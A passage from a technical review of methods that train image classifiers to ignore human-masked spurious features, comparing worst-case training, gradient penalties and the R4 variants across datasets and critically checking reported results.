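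Certificates can also protect against adversarial patches, which are regions such as stickers whose pixels an attacker can set freely. Chiang and colleagues used IBP for this in 2020. The attacker chooses where the patch goes, so the defence has to cover every possible location, whereas a human mask specifies the location in advance.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the predictions agree. It shows that earlier defences of this type cannot certify an image if a patch has already changed the model's prediction. Its method certified 35.1% of such images on ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide.

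A hospital tag poses a similar problem, because it is already in the image when the X-ray reaches the model. IBP can handle this if the mask is known and the budget spans the full range of pixel values. The box around the tagged X-ray then includes the same X-ray without the tag, so a certificate for either X-ray guarantees the same prediction for both.

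## Which method did best in experiments, and at what cost?

Adding the gradient penalty to one of the worst-case methods gave the best results in the 2023 experiments. On the synthetic Decoy-MNIST images, PGD-Ex alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.4% and the gradient penalty alone reached 46.2%, but the two together reached 95.8%. The combinations gained much less on real photographs, where the differences between PGD-Ex, IBP-Ex and the combinations were often within the noise.

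### The four datasets

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on four image datasets, using small networks for three of them and a medium-sized pretrained one for the fourth:

| Dataset | Task | What the mask covers | Network | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | Ten digits | The half of the image that holds the decoy | Dense layers of 512 units | The decoy indicates a random wrong digit |
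| Plant leaves | Healthy or diseased | The background | Four convolutional and three dense layers | One average value replaces the background |
| Skin lesions | Cancerous or not | The coloured patch, if there is one | Four convolutional and three dense layers | Ordinary images in three groups |
| Salient-ImageNet | Six kinds of animal | Regions that people judged irrelevant | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Ordinary images, and images with added noise |

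Decoy-MNIST is deliberately hard. All the methods did about equally well on an earlier version with a much smaller decoy, so Heo and colleagues enlarged the decoy to half the image and made every pixel in it reveal the label.

The plant collection has 1,906 photographs of diseased sugar beet leaves and 504 of healthy ones. Earlier work found that ordinary models used the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory to test on, so they filled in the background of the test images instead.

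The skin lesion collection has 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 non-cancerous images. Patches appear only in the non-cancerous images, so the mask is empty for every cancerous image.

The Salient-ImageNet experiments used about 600 images from six classes: rhinoceros beetle, dowitcher, Alaskan tundra wolf, dragonfly, gorilla and snoek fish. Annotators had identified at least one spurious feature for each class.

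Two of the paper's network listings seem to be swapped, which matters for anyone repeating the experiments. The listing headed Decoy-MNIST has two outputs, and the one headed skin lesions has ten.

For the first three datasets, the reported standard deviations are across three training runs of each method with different random seeds. They don't include the uncertainty from a small test set. The plant test set, a quarter of the images, has about 126 healthy leaves. At 80% accuracy, a fresh sample of that size would typically shift the result by about 3.6 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 0.3 makes the plant results look more precise than they are.

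### Results on digits, leaves and skin lesions

The comparison includes group distributionally robust optimisation (G-DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied on the waterbird images. G-DRO uses a group label for each training example instead of masks, and concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to G-DRO because a mask carries more information than a group label.

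Each cell gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over three runs. "Penalty" means the gradient penalty.

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.1 ± 1.3 | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 2.4 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| G-DRO | 64.1 ± 0.1 | 28.1 ± 0.1 | 74.2 ± 5.8 | 58.0 ± 4.6 | 66.6 ± 5.4 | 58.5 ± 10.7 |
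| Gradient penalty | 72.5 ± 1.7 | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 76.4 ± 2.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 14.5 ± 1.8 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 67.9 ± 10.3 | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 73.4 ± 1.0 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 76.3 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 77.1 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 79.8 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 78.7 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 76.6 ± 3.5 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 75.1 ± 1.2 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
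| PGD-Ex + penalty | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| IBP-Ex + penalty | 96.9 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 78.4 ± 0.5 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

Heo and colleagues summarise the combinations as reducing error by 20–90% compared with the best earlier method. In the table, worst-group error falls by about 92% on the digits, 37% on the leaves and 17% on the skin lesions. The reduction is largest on the digits, a dataset that Heo and colleagues built to be difficult for the earlier methods. When Ghitu and colleagues later reran IBP-Ex and its combination with the penalty on these datasets, some of the figures were very different.

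The G-DRO result on the digits is suspicious, because it's hard to see how the method could raise average accuracy from 15.1% to 64.1%. The groups are the ten digits, and the decoy is correct on every training image, so giving more weight to one digit never shows the model an example where the decoy is wrong.

The paper's table of sensitivity to settings adds to the doubt. For the gradient penalty with a weight of 10, it gives 64.1 ± 0.1 on average and 28.1 ± 0.1 in the worst group, the same figures that the main table gives for G-DRO. The neighbouring weights of 5 and 20 gave averages of only 39.2% and 49.1%. Someone probably copied a row into the wrong place, but the paper doesn't show which method the figures belong to. No setting in the sensitivity table reproduces the gradient penalty's 72.5% in the main results, possibly because Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay for those results.

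On the leaves, IBP-Ex with the penalty did best, closely followed by PGD-Ex alone. PGD-Ex did slightly worse there with the penalty (76.7%) than without it (78.5%), although Heo and colleagues write that the combined methods are better than their constituents on all the datasets. The difference is within the variation between runs.

The test on leaves also favours Avg-Ex, PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex because they alter the background during training, which prepares the network for unusual backgrounds. A network with standard training is not given a blank background until the test. Some of the gain could come from that preparation rather than from greater reliance on the leaf.

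In a further test, Heo and colleagues added noise to the background instead of filling it in. With the strongest noise, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% after standard training, 34.8% with the gradient penalty and 50.8% with PGD-Ex and the penalty together. With the weakest noise, the penalty and the combination were about equal, at 66.1% and 67.2%. The comparison didn't include PGD-Ex alone, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the combined result.

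### What changed on the skin lesions

Worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions rose from 55.9% with standard training to 67.5% with the best combination. The accuracy for each group shows where the gain came from:

| Method | Non-cancerous, patch | Non-cancerous, no patch | Cancerous | Mean of the two groups without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
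| G-DRO | 63.2 | 72.4 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 98.9 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 97.8 | 62.3 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| PGD-Ex + penalty | 98.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| IBP-Ex + penalty | 99.6 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the two groups without patches, where the model must judge by the lesion or some other feature. This average barely changes, because every method recognised more of the harmless lesions without patches but fewer of the cancers. With the gradient penalty, for example, the share of cancers missed rose from about 20% to 37%.

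Heo and colleagues reasonably interpret the smaller gap between these two groups as a sign that the model depends less on the patch. If a patch counts as evidence against cancer, its absence counts as evidence for cancer, so a model that uses the patch will classify too many patch-free lesions as cancerous. But raising the threshold for a cancer diagnosis would also shrink the gap without changing how the model uses the patch, and worst-group accuracy can't distinguish between these two explanations.

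Rieger and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and they too found only a small gain on images without patches.

The average accuracies for this dataset are also inconsistent. For seven of the nine methods, the reported average equals the mean of the three groups. For CDEP and IBP-Ex, that mean would be 77.7% and 78.2%, but the paper gives 73.4% and 75.1%. Those two figures may be averages over the two labels instead. At 78.2%, IBP-Ex would be about level with PGD-Ex and with the combined method that includes IBP-Ex, so its apparent weakness in average accuracy may not be real.

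### Relative core sensitivity on Salient-ImageNet

On Salient-ImageNet, Heo and colleagues used relative core sensitivity (RCS), a score that Singla and colleagues introduced. It compares two accuracies. Let A be the accuracy when Gaussian noise covers the masked region, and B the accuracy when the same noise covers the core features. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. If ā is the mean of A and B, then

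RCS = 100 · (A − B) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

A model that depends on the core features should lose more accuracy when noise covers them, which makes A larger than B. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so the best score is 100.

When ā is above one half, the formula has a simpler form. If e_A and e_B are the two error rates, then

RCS = 100 · (e_B − e_A) / (e_B + e_A)

A model that makes errors on 10% of images with masked noise and 30% with core noise scores 50, as does a model with error rates of 1% and 3%. The score depends on the ratio of the two error rates, so a few images can change it greatly when both rates are low. For example, a model that makes no errors with masked noise and one error with core noise scores 100, the maximum.

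The last column below converts each score into this ratio:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with strong masked noise | RCS | Errors with core noise for each error with masked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.4% | 87.5% | 47.9 | 2.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% | 52.5 | 3.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 93.8% | 90.2% | 58.7 | 3.8 |
| PGD-Ex + penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% | 65.0 | 4.7 |

The combination has the best RCS and loses only 0.8 points under strong masked noise, compared with 8.9 points for standard training. It also reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, while the gradient penalty alone reduces it by 8.1 points.

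The test set, though, had only 150 images (a quarter of 600), so the combination's loss of 0.8 points is about one image, and its 1.8-point deficit in ordinary accuracy is about three. Heo and colleagues give no standard deviations for this dataset and did not run Avg-Ex or IBP-Ex on it. The noise also resembles the changes that PGD-Ex trains against, a weakness shared by the tests of Core Risk Minimization.

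### Why the combination worked so well on Decoy-MNIST

To combine the methods, Heo and colleagues simply add their loss terms. The objective sums the following over all examples (x, y, m):

ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + α · (masked worst-case loss) + λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x; θ)‖²

PGD or IBP supplies the worst-case loss, and λ, the weight of the gradient penalty, was 1 in every experiment with IBP-Ex.

Heo and colleagues support the combination with gradient measurements on Decoy-MNIST. The penalty weakened the model's response to the digit as well as the decoy, and IBP-Ex left some reliance on the decoy. They say the combined model had both a small masked gradient and a small ratio of masked to core gradient, which would explain its accuracy, but they don't give the figures for that model.

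One weakness of this diagnostic is that the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the output. Doubling every logit doubles the gradient but leaves every prediction the same. The masked gradient was about 3,000 times larger with IBP-Ex than with the penalty, but dividing by the median ratios of masked to core gradient suggests that the core gradient was also larger, by a factor of roughly 15,000. Much of the difference may therefore come from scale.

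The ratio doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't predict accuracy well. The ratio was five times better with IBP-Ex, yet the gradient penalty had higher average accuracy. Neither measurement detects dependence on the decoy away from the training images.

Results at different settings give stronger evidence that both terms matter. With λ = 1, the worst-group accuracy of PGD-Ex with the penalty was 30.0% at κ = 0.1, between 91.3% and 95.8% for κ from 1 to 4, and 86.3% at κ = 5. Without the penalty, PGD-Ex averaged no more than 58.6% at any κ. With κ fixed at 3, the combination reached at least 93% for λ between 0.1 and 1.5, but only 57.2% at λ = 0.0001. The gain therefore requires a perturbation large enough to disrupt the decoy and a moderately strong penalty, but neither needs precise tuning.

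It is less clear why the two terms help each other. Heo and colleagues argue that worst-case training struggles when the masked region has many features, and that the gradient penalty makes up for this. Their linear example, with D copies of the label in the masked region, doesn't support that explanation. If a total weight W is spread evenly over the copies, the sum of the squared gradients is W²/D. The penalty therefore weakens as D grows, as does the effect of independent noise, but the exact worst-case loss does not weaken.

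Another possible explanation is that the penalty makes the network smoother around each training image, leaving fewer minor peaks where PGD can get stuck. The worst-case term would then catch changes in the output that lie too far from the training image for the penalty to detect. Measuring how close PGD came to the true maximum with and without the penalty would help test this idea, but the paper reports no such measurement.

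The benefit extends to some other explanation penalties on Decoy-MNIST:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
| PGD-Ex + integrated gradients penalty | 80.5 ± 2.1 | 62.1 ± 6.8 |
| PGD-Ex + CDEP | 84.8 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 1.6 |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |

The CDEP penalty evidently helped the worst-case search, even though it did no better than standard training when used alone.

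Heo and colleagues also tested a small three-layer vision transformer. PGD-Ex raised its average accuracy from 10.0% to 64.6%. With a penalty on its attention maps instead, the model reached only 19.0%, and adding that penalty to PGD-Ex made no clear difference (63.1%).

More recent work gives another reason not to expect the benefits of loss terms to add up when the terms are combined. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut: a coloured square, the type of background or a colour cast. They trained a ResNet-18 and a larger vision transformer with four loss terms, separately and together. Two of the terms constrain the input gradient, and one of those closely resembles the gradient penalty. The other two alter the training images, for example by removing everything except the object.

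When the shortcut was broken, altering the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while constraining the gradients raised it by at most 1.6. Using all four terms together helped with some of the coloured squares but often lost some of the gain from the best single term. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the terms interfere with each other. They did not search for the best joint weights, and none of their terms uses a worst-case search, so the result doesn't contradict the one on Decoy-MNIST. It shows that combining objectives can fail to help even when they all use the same human annotations.

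They also used a more direct diagnostic than gradients, subtracting each model's accuracy on images containing only the shortcut from its accuracy on images containing only the object. Constraining gradients moved up to 14 percentage points more of the models' attribution onto the object, but the changes in what the models relied on were smaller and less consistent. A low masked gradient after training with a gradient penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the masked region, because the training optimised that quantity.

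### Removing the patch

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex had almost the same worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions. To compare them further, Heo and colleagues took the non-cancerous test images with patches and replaced each patch with a mean colour, so that it looked like skin. A model that ignores the patch should classify these images as accurately as the originals.

| Method | With the patch | Patch replaced | Other non-cancerous images without patches |
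|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 | 65.4 ± 5.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 | 68.4 ± 3.4 |
| IBP-Ex + penalty | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 | 66.6 ± 3.1 |

Accuracy fell by about 37 points with PGD-Ex and 17 with IBP-Ex. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to damaging changes that PGD misses but the IBP bound covers. That fits the theory, but the bound covers replacing the patch only if that change lies inside the box, and the paper doesn't give the κ it used for this comparison.

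Chance could easily produce the 19-point difference between the two methods' means. With standard deviations near 17 and only three runs each, the uncertainty in that difference is about 14 points. The table also has no row for standard training or for the gradient penalty, so it doesn't show how much either method improved on them.

It suggests that none of these models had stopped using the patch. Heo and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the patched images is high partly because the lesions in them appear at a smaller scale and are easier to classify. But when the patch was removed, PGD-Ex's accuracy on these same lesions dropped to about its level on other harmless lesions. The 99.0% score therefore seems to depend heavily on the patch, even though the model was trained to ignore it.

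The replacement colour could also have affected the result, as it did in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's work on chest X-rays. They filled the corner that contained text with the image's mean intensity and measured where one attention head focused. Its attention to the lungs rose nearly eightfold, as hoped, but its attention to the corner also rose, because the uniform grey square stood out from its surroundings.

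They then used inpainting, which fills a region with texture that continues from the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In images where the head had focused on the corner, its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average. In the others, it was almost unchanged, with a factor of 0.99. The gain was much smaller than with the grey square, but it was specific to images where the head had focused on the corner text.

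They measured attention rather than diagnoses, so their result doesn't prove that a flat fill would change a skin lesion classifier's answer. It does identify a possible error in the test. If the flat area is unlike the network's training images, accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the patch, and the test will overstate how much the network relies on the patch. If the patch's outline remains visible, the network may still recognise the patch, and the test will understate that reliance.

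A useful control would be to fill an equally large area of ordinary skin and see whether accuracy also falls. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison between swapping X-ray markers and swapping random patches. Inpainting the patch would reduce the problem further. The same concern applies to the leaf images, where the whole background becomes one flat colour and the leaf's outline stands out sharply.

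### Training time

Heo and colleagues measured training time on the skin lesions with one type of graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti:

| Method | Time relative to standard training |
|---|---|
| IBP-Ex | 2.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 2.3 |
| IBP-Ex + penalty | 3.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 4.9 |
| PGD-Ex + penalty | 7.0 |

According to the text beside these figures, IBP-Ex is ten times faster than PGD-Ex, but the measured times, 4.9 and 2.2, differ by a factor of only about 2.2. IBP-Ex with the penalty supposedly takes a third of the time of PGD-Ex, but those measured times differ by a factor of only 1.4. IBP-Ex also uses 2.5 times less memory than PGD-Ex according to the text, but the table contains no memory measurements.

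A rough count of the computation supports the table. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of compute, and a backward pass takes one unit for the input gradient and another for the parameter gradients. An ordinary training step then takes three units. Each PGD step needs only a forward pass and the input gradient, so seven steps take 14 units. Training on both the clean and the perturbed image takes another six, for a total of 20 units, or about 6.7 times standard training.

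IBP-Ex uses one clean pass and a bound that takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. Including backward passes, the total is nine units, three times as much as standard training. The estimates for IBP-Ex and PGD are both higher than the measured times, perhaps because some work, such as loading images, takes equally long for every method. But their ratio is 2.2, the same as the measured ratio. A tenfold gap would require about 42 PGD steps instead of seven.

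These times are for one training run and exclude the search for good settings. Heo and colleagues tried four penalty weights and four levels of weight decay for the gradient penalty. If they ran every pair, the 16 runs would take about 37 times as long as one standard run. PGD-Ex with five values of κ would take about 25 times as long. A method that works over a wide range of settings can therefore take less time overall, even if each run is slower. On Decoy-MNIST, this favours PGD-Ex with the penalty, although its runs are the slowest.

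### Choosing a solver

IBP-Ex is attractive for a small network because it is faster than PGD-Ex and had similar worst-group accuracy on the digits and skin lesions. On the leaves, it did better than PGD-Ex only with the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues expect PGD-Ex to scale to larger networks without problems, but the largest one they used was a ResNet-18, on about 600 images. Avg-Ex is the simplest of the three to implement. It helped considerably on the leaves, where the shortcut seemed fragile, but did no better than standard training on the skin lesions.

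| | Avg-Ex | PGD-Ex | IBP-Ex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of estimate | Average loss over random changes, usually well below the maximum | Loss at one damaging change, never above the maximum | Upper bound on the loss, never below the maximum |
| Training time relative to standard training | Not reported; grows with the number of random draws | 4.9 with seven steps | 2.2 |
| Scale | Works with large networks; Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a close relative of it | Tested up to a ResNet-18 | Tested with seven layers; recommended for fewer than four |
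| Typical failure | Random changes cancel out across a large masked region | The search stops at a lesser peak, or starts where the loss is flat | The bound is too loose, or training fails to converge at the κ needed to erase the shortcut |

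## Does it help to bound the gradient as well as the prediction?

The combined methods of 2023 control the prediction throughout the box, but they penalise the gradient only at the training example. Ghitu and colleagues replaced both parts with a single term that covers the gradient throughout the box. Their method, robustly right for the right reasons (R4), minimises this loss, summed over all examples (x, y, m):

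Σ { ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + ε ⊙ m; θ)‖ }

The maximum is over the same masked perturbations as before. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With κ = 0, the second term is the ordinary gradient penalty without the square. R4 has no separate term for the worst-case prediction, because limiting the gradient also limits how far the prediction can move.

In the four-pixel X-ray, the step model uses only the tag, yet its gradient penalty is zero. R4 can still penalize it because R4 takes the maximum gradient over the box. With κ = 0.3, the box around image A reaches down to a tag value of 0.7, where the slope is 10, so the R4 term is 10. Masked worst-case training with the same κ raises the loss only from 0.08 to 0.13. With κ = 0.2, the box stays on the flat part, so the R4 term is zero too.

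For a linear model, κ does not affect the R4 term, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In the two-weight example, the R4 term is 3λ for the shortcut model and 0.2λ for the core model, so the core model has the lower loss whenever λ is above about 0.008. Under worst-case training with κ = 8/255, the shortcut model had the lower loss. R4 can therefore work with a smaller κ than worst-case training needs if the model uses the shortcut roughly linearly.

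### From a small gradient to a steady output

Suppose the masked gradient has a norm of at most G everywhere in the box. Ghitu and colleagues state that if x′ differs from x by a masked perturbation of length at most r, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ G · r · (1 + r/2)

Their proof expands f around x and uses G to bound the first-order term. Bounding the remainder requires a bound on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which the proof wrongly treats as following trivially from G. For example, the function 0.01 · sin(100x₂) has a slope of at most 1, but its second derivative reaches 100.

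The stated bound is still true, but the extra factor of 1 + r/2 is unnecessary. By the mean value theorem, the output changes along a straight line by at most the steepest slope on the line times the line's length. The line from x to x′ stays inside the box, so the change is at most G · r.

This correction weakens one of their arguments against combining IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty, which is that the combination omits the higher-order term, G · r²/2. That term comes from the faulty step, and IBP-Ex bounds the output itself, including the effect of curvature.

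The sine function also shows a drawback of R4. The function's output varies by only 0.02, which is harmless, but R4 penalizes it substantially for its slope of 1, whereas a worst-case loss would barely penalize it.

The length r can be large even when κ is modest. If a patch has 900 pixels and each can change by 1, the far corner of the box is √900 = 30 away. To guarantee that the logit moves by less than 1, the norm of the masked gradient must stay below 1/30.

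### A claimed advantage for large masks

Ghitu and colleagues also argue that R4 handles large masked regions better than IBP-Ex. They consider a linear regression with k irrelevant features and compare limits on the norm of the masked weights w. If IBP-Ex keeps the output from changing by more than τ, they derive

‖w‖ ≤ √k · τ/κ

For R4, which penalises the norm directly, the paper gives the bound ‖w‖ ≤ τ. It concludes that IBP-Ex weakens as the masked region grows. However, τ is the size of a gradient for R4 and a change in the output for IBP-Ex.

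The factor √k appears because the proof perturbs one feature at a time, limits each weight to τ/κ, and then combines the k limits. IBP-Ex perturbs all the masked features together, and its bound is exact for a linear model. The largest change in the output is κ times the sum of the absolute weights, so keeping that change within τ keeps the sum within τ/κ. The norm can't exceed the sum, so ‖w‖ ≤ τ/κ, without the factor of √k.

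In this linear setting, the comparison can even favour IBP-Ex. Suppose there are 900 masked features with κ = 1, and training reduces the quantity each method minimises to 0.3. With IBP-Ex, the output moves by at most 0.3 anywhere in the box. With R4, each weight could be 0.01, since the norm of 900 such weights is 0.3. Those weights add up to 9, so changing all the features together moves the output by 9.

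The shortcut model has the same problem when its tag covers 900 pixels with a weight of 3/900 each. Removing the tag lowers the logit by 3, as in the one-pixel version, but the R4 term is 0.1λ instead of 3λ. A larger λ can compensate, so the right λ depends on the size of the mask.

### Sampling, searching and bounding

Finding the largest gradient exactly is intractable for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it in three ways, which mirror the earlier methods for the loss:

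- **Rand-R4** draws random points from the box and keeps the largest value.
- **Adv-R4** uses PGD to search for a point with a large value.
- **Cert-R4** computes an upper bound with interval arithmetic.

Rand-R4 keeps the largest sample, whereas Avg-Ex takes the mean, but it can still fall well short of the maximum in a large patch.

Adv-R4 has to differentiate a gradient, which is a problem in ReLU networks. Their logits are linear within each region where no unit switches on or off, so the gradient there is constant and gives the search no direction to follow. Wicker and colleagues had this problem when testing a similar search, and they replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth alternative. The networks that Ghitu and colleagues list for the digits, leaves and skin images all use ReLUs. Searching on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would partly avoid the problem, since that loss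 is curved even where the logits are linear.

Cert-R4 uses the interval method that Wicker and colleagues developed to certify explanations. After the forward intervals, it works backwards through the network:

1. For each ReLU, it checks the interval of the unit's input. If the interval is entirely positive, the slope is 1. If it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. If it includes both signs, the slope can be anything from 0 to 1.
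2. It starts from the gradient at the output and passes an interval of possible gradients back through each layer's weights.
3. At each ReLU, it multiplies the gradient interval by the slope interval, taking the lowest and highest of the four products of their endpoints.

This gives each input feature an interval that contains every gradient that can occur in the box. For image A and the step model with κ = 1, each ReLU may be on or off. One contributes between 0 and 10 and the other between −10 and 0, so the interval is −10 to 10. The true gradient is either 0 or 10, so the bound of 10 on its size is exact here.

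Backward intervals can also preserve a cancellation that forward intervals lose. The earlier two-unit network adds max(0, x₁ + x₂) to max(0, x₁ − x₂). With x₁ = 1 and x₂ within 0.9 of zero, both units stay on, and their slopes along x₂ are exactly 1 and −1. Cert-R4 therefore correctly computes a gradient of 0 for the masked input, which has no effect in this box. The IBP-Ex loss is 0.598, although the true loss is 0.127 throughout the box. The gradient bound becomes loose only if some units might switch on or off within the box, but the looseness then grows from layer to layer.

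Ghitu and colleagues also count the computation for each method. If F is the time for a forward pass, B the time for a backward pass and n the number of samples or search steps, the estimates cost:

| Variant | Time per example | With n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rand-R4 | n(F + B) | 7(F + B) |
| Adv-R4 | 2n(F + B) | 14(F + B) |
| Cert-R4 | 2(F + B) | 2(F + B) |

By this count, Cert-R4 requires the least computation, although the paper elsewhere describes Adv-R4 as one of the more efficient variants. The count leaves out the extra pass that updates the parameters, and the paper reports no measured training times.

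The interval method works only on layers that are linear apart from their activation functions. Wicker and colleagues could not apply it to pooling or batch normalisation, which are common in large image networks. They also found the bounds too loose for such networks.

### The printed update rules

The R4 objective penalises the size of the masked gradient, but the rules that Ghitu and colleagues print for all three variants measure how much the gradient changes:

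‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + ε ⊙ m)‖

For a linear model, this is always zero. The shortcut model with weights (1, 3) would therefore incur no penalty, even though its R4 term should be 3λ. Contrary to their claim, the value they give for Cert-R4 isn't an upper bound on the R4 objective, since it is 0 here. A valid bound would use whichever end of each gradient interval is further from zero.

The rules for Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 also leave out the mask when they measure the change, so they would count changes in the core gradient. Adv-R4 starts its search at x, where the change is zero. This is the minimum, so the search has no slope to follow and would need a random start.

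The focus on change in the gradient probably comes from the earlier work. Wicker and colleagues wanted explanations that stay the same under small perturbations, and a linear model is ideal for that. Removing a shortcut also requires the model's gradient on the masked region to be small.

Cert-R4's high accuracy suggests that the actual training penalised the gradient's size in some form, because under the printed formulas a network could use the decoy linearly without being penalised. For anyone reproducing the results, it would be safer to check the released code before relying on the formulas.

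### Results on images

The 2025 experiments used six datasets. Two are image sets with synthetic decoys, and a third, also synthetic, consists of film reviews. The other three are the skin lesion, plant leaf and Salient-ImageNet images from the 2023 work.

These experiments use a different version of Decoy-MNIST from the one in the 2023 paper. The decoy is a small grey patch in a random corner, as in Ross and colleagues' version, whereas Heo and colleagues used a half-image decoy. Standard training averages 63.9% with the corner patch and 15.1% with the half-image decoy, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

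Decoy-DERM is a new dataset of small skin images from a medical collection, with a coloured patch in one corner. The colour matches the label only in the training images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent with its standard deviation. The smoothed penalty averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image before penalising it.

| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Skin lesions | Leaves |
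|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Smoothed penalty | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| IBP-Ex + penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
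| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

The clearest result is on Decoy-MNIST, where Cert-R4 beats IBP-Ex plus the gradient penalty by 6.6 points, with little variation between runs. The baseline may be weak, though, because Ghitu and colleagues report 92.2% for the gradient penalty alone and 97.0% for Cert-R4, while Ross and colleagues reached about 96% average accuracy with the gradient penalty alone on their own corner-patch digits.

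Ghitu and colleagues summarise their results as 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. Compared with IBP-Ex plus the penalty, Cert-R4 reduces worst-group error by 56% on Decoy-MNIST and by about 26% on both Decoy-DERM and the leaves. On the skin lesions, Cert-R4 reduces it by only 2% and Rand-R4 by 25%, but Rand-R4 does worse than the baseline on the leaves. A user would have to know in advance which variant suits the data to get the full benefit.

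The comparison also leaves out PGD-Ex and its combination with the gradient penalty. In the 2023 results, that combination had the best worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions and tied for the best on the digits. On the leaves, IBP-Ex with the penalty scored 80.1% in the 2023 results but 76.0% in the rerun, so Cert-R4 beats the original result by only about two points.

Several of the worst-group figures also have a more basic problem. In any one run, the worst group's accuracy cannot exceed the average. On Decoy-DERM, the gradient penalty scored 68.4% on average and 68.3% in the worst group. If the second figure is the mean of each run's worst group, the two accuracies must have been nearly equal in every run, and their standard deviations should be nearly equal too, but they are 1.7 for the average and 8.8 for the worst group.

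The most likely explanation is that Ghitu and colleagues averaged each group's accuracy over the runs before picking the lower group. Suppose one run scores 60% and 77% on the two groups, and the next scores 77% and 60%. This procedure would give 68.5%, even though the worst-group accuracy was 60% in both runs.

If this explanation is right, we can roughly estimate typical worst-group accuracy from the spreads. It would be about 74% for Cert-R4 on Decoy-DERM, and about 45% instead of 66.5% for Rand-R4 on the leaves. The average accuracies are safer to compare. On Decoy-DERM, Cert-R4 averaged 78.2 ± 0.6%, and the next best method, Adv-R4, averaged 72.3 ± 0.6%.

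### Skin lesions and ImageNet

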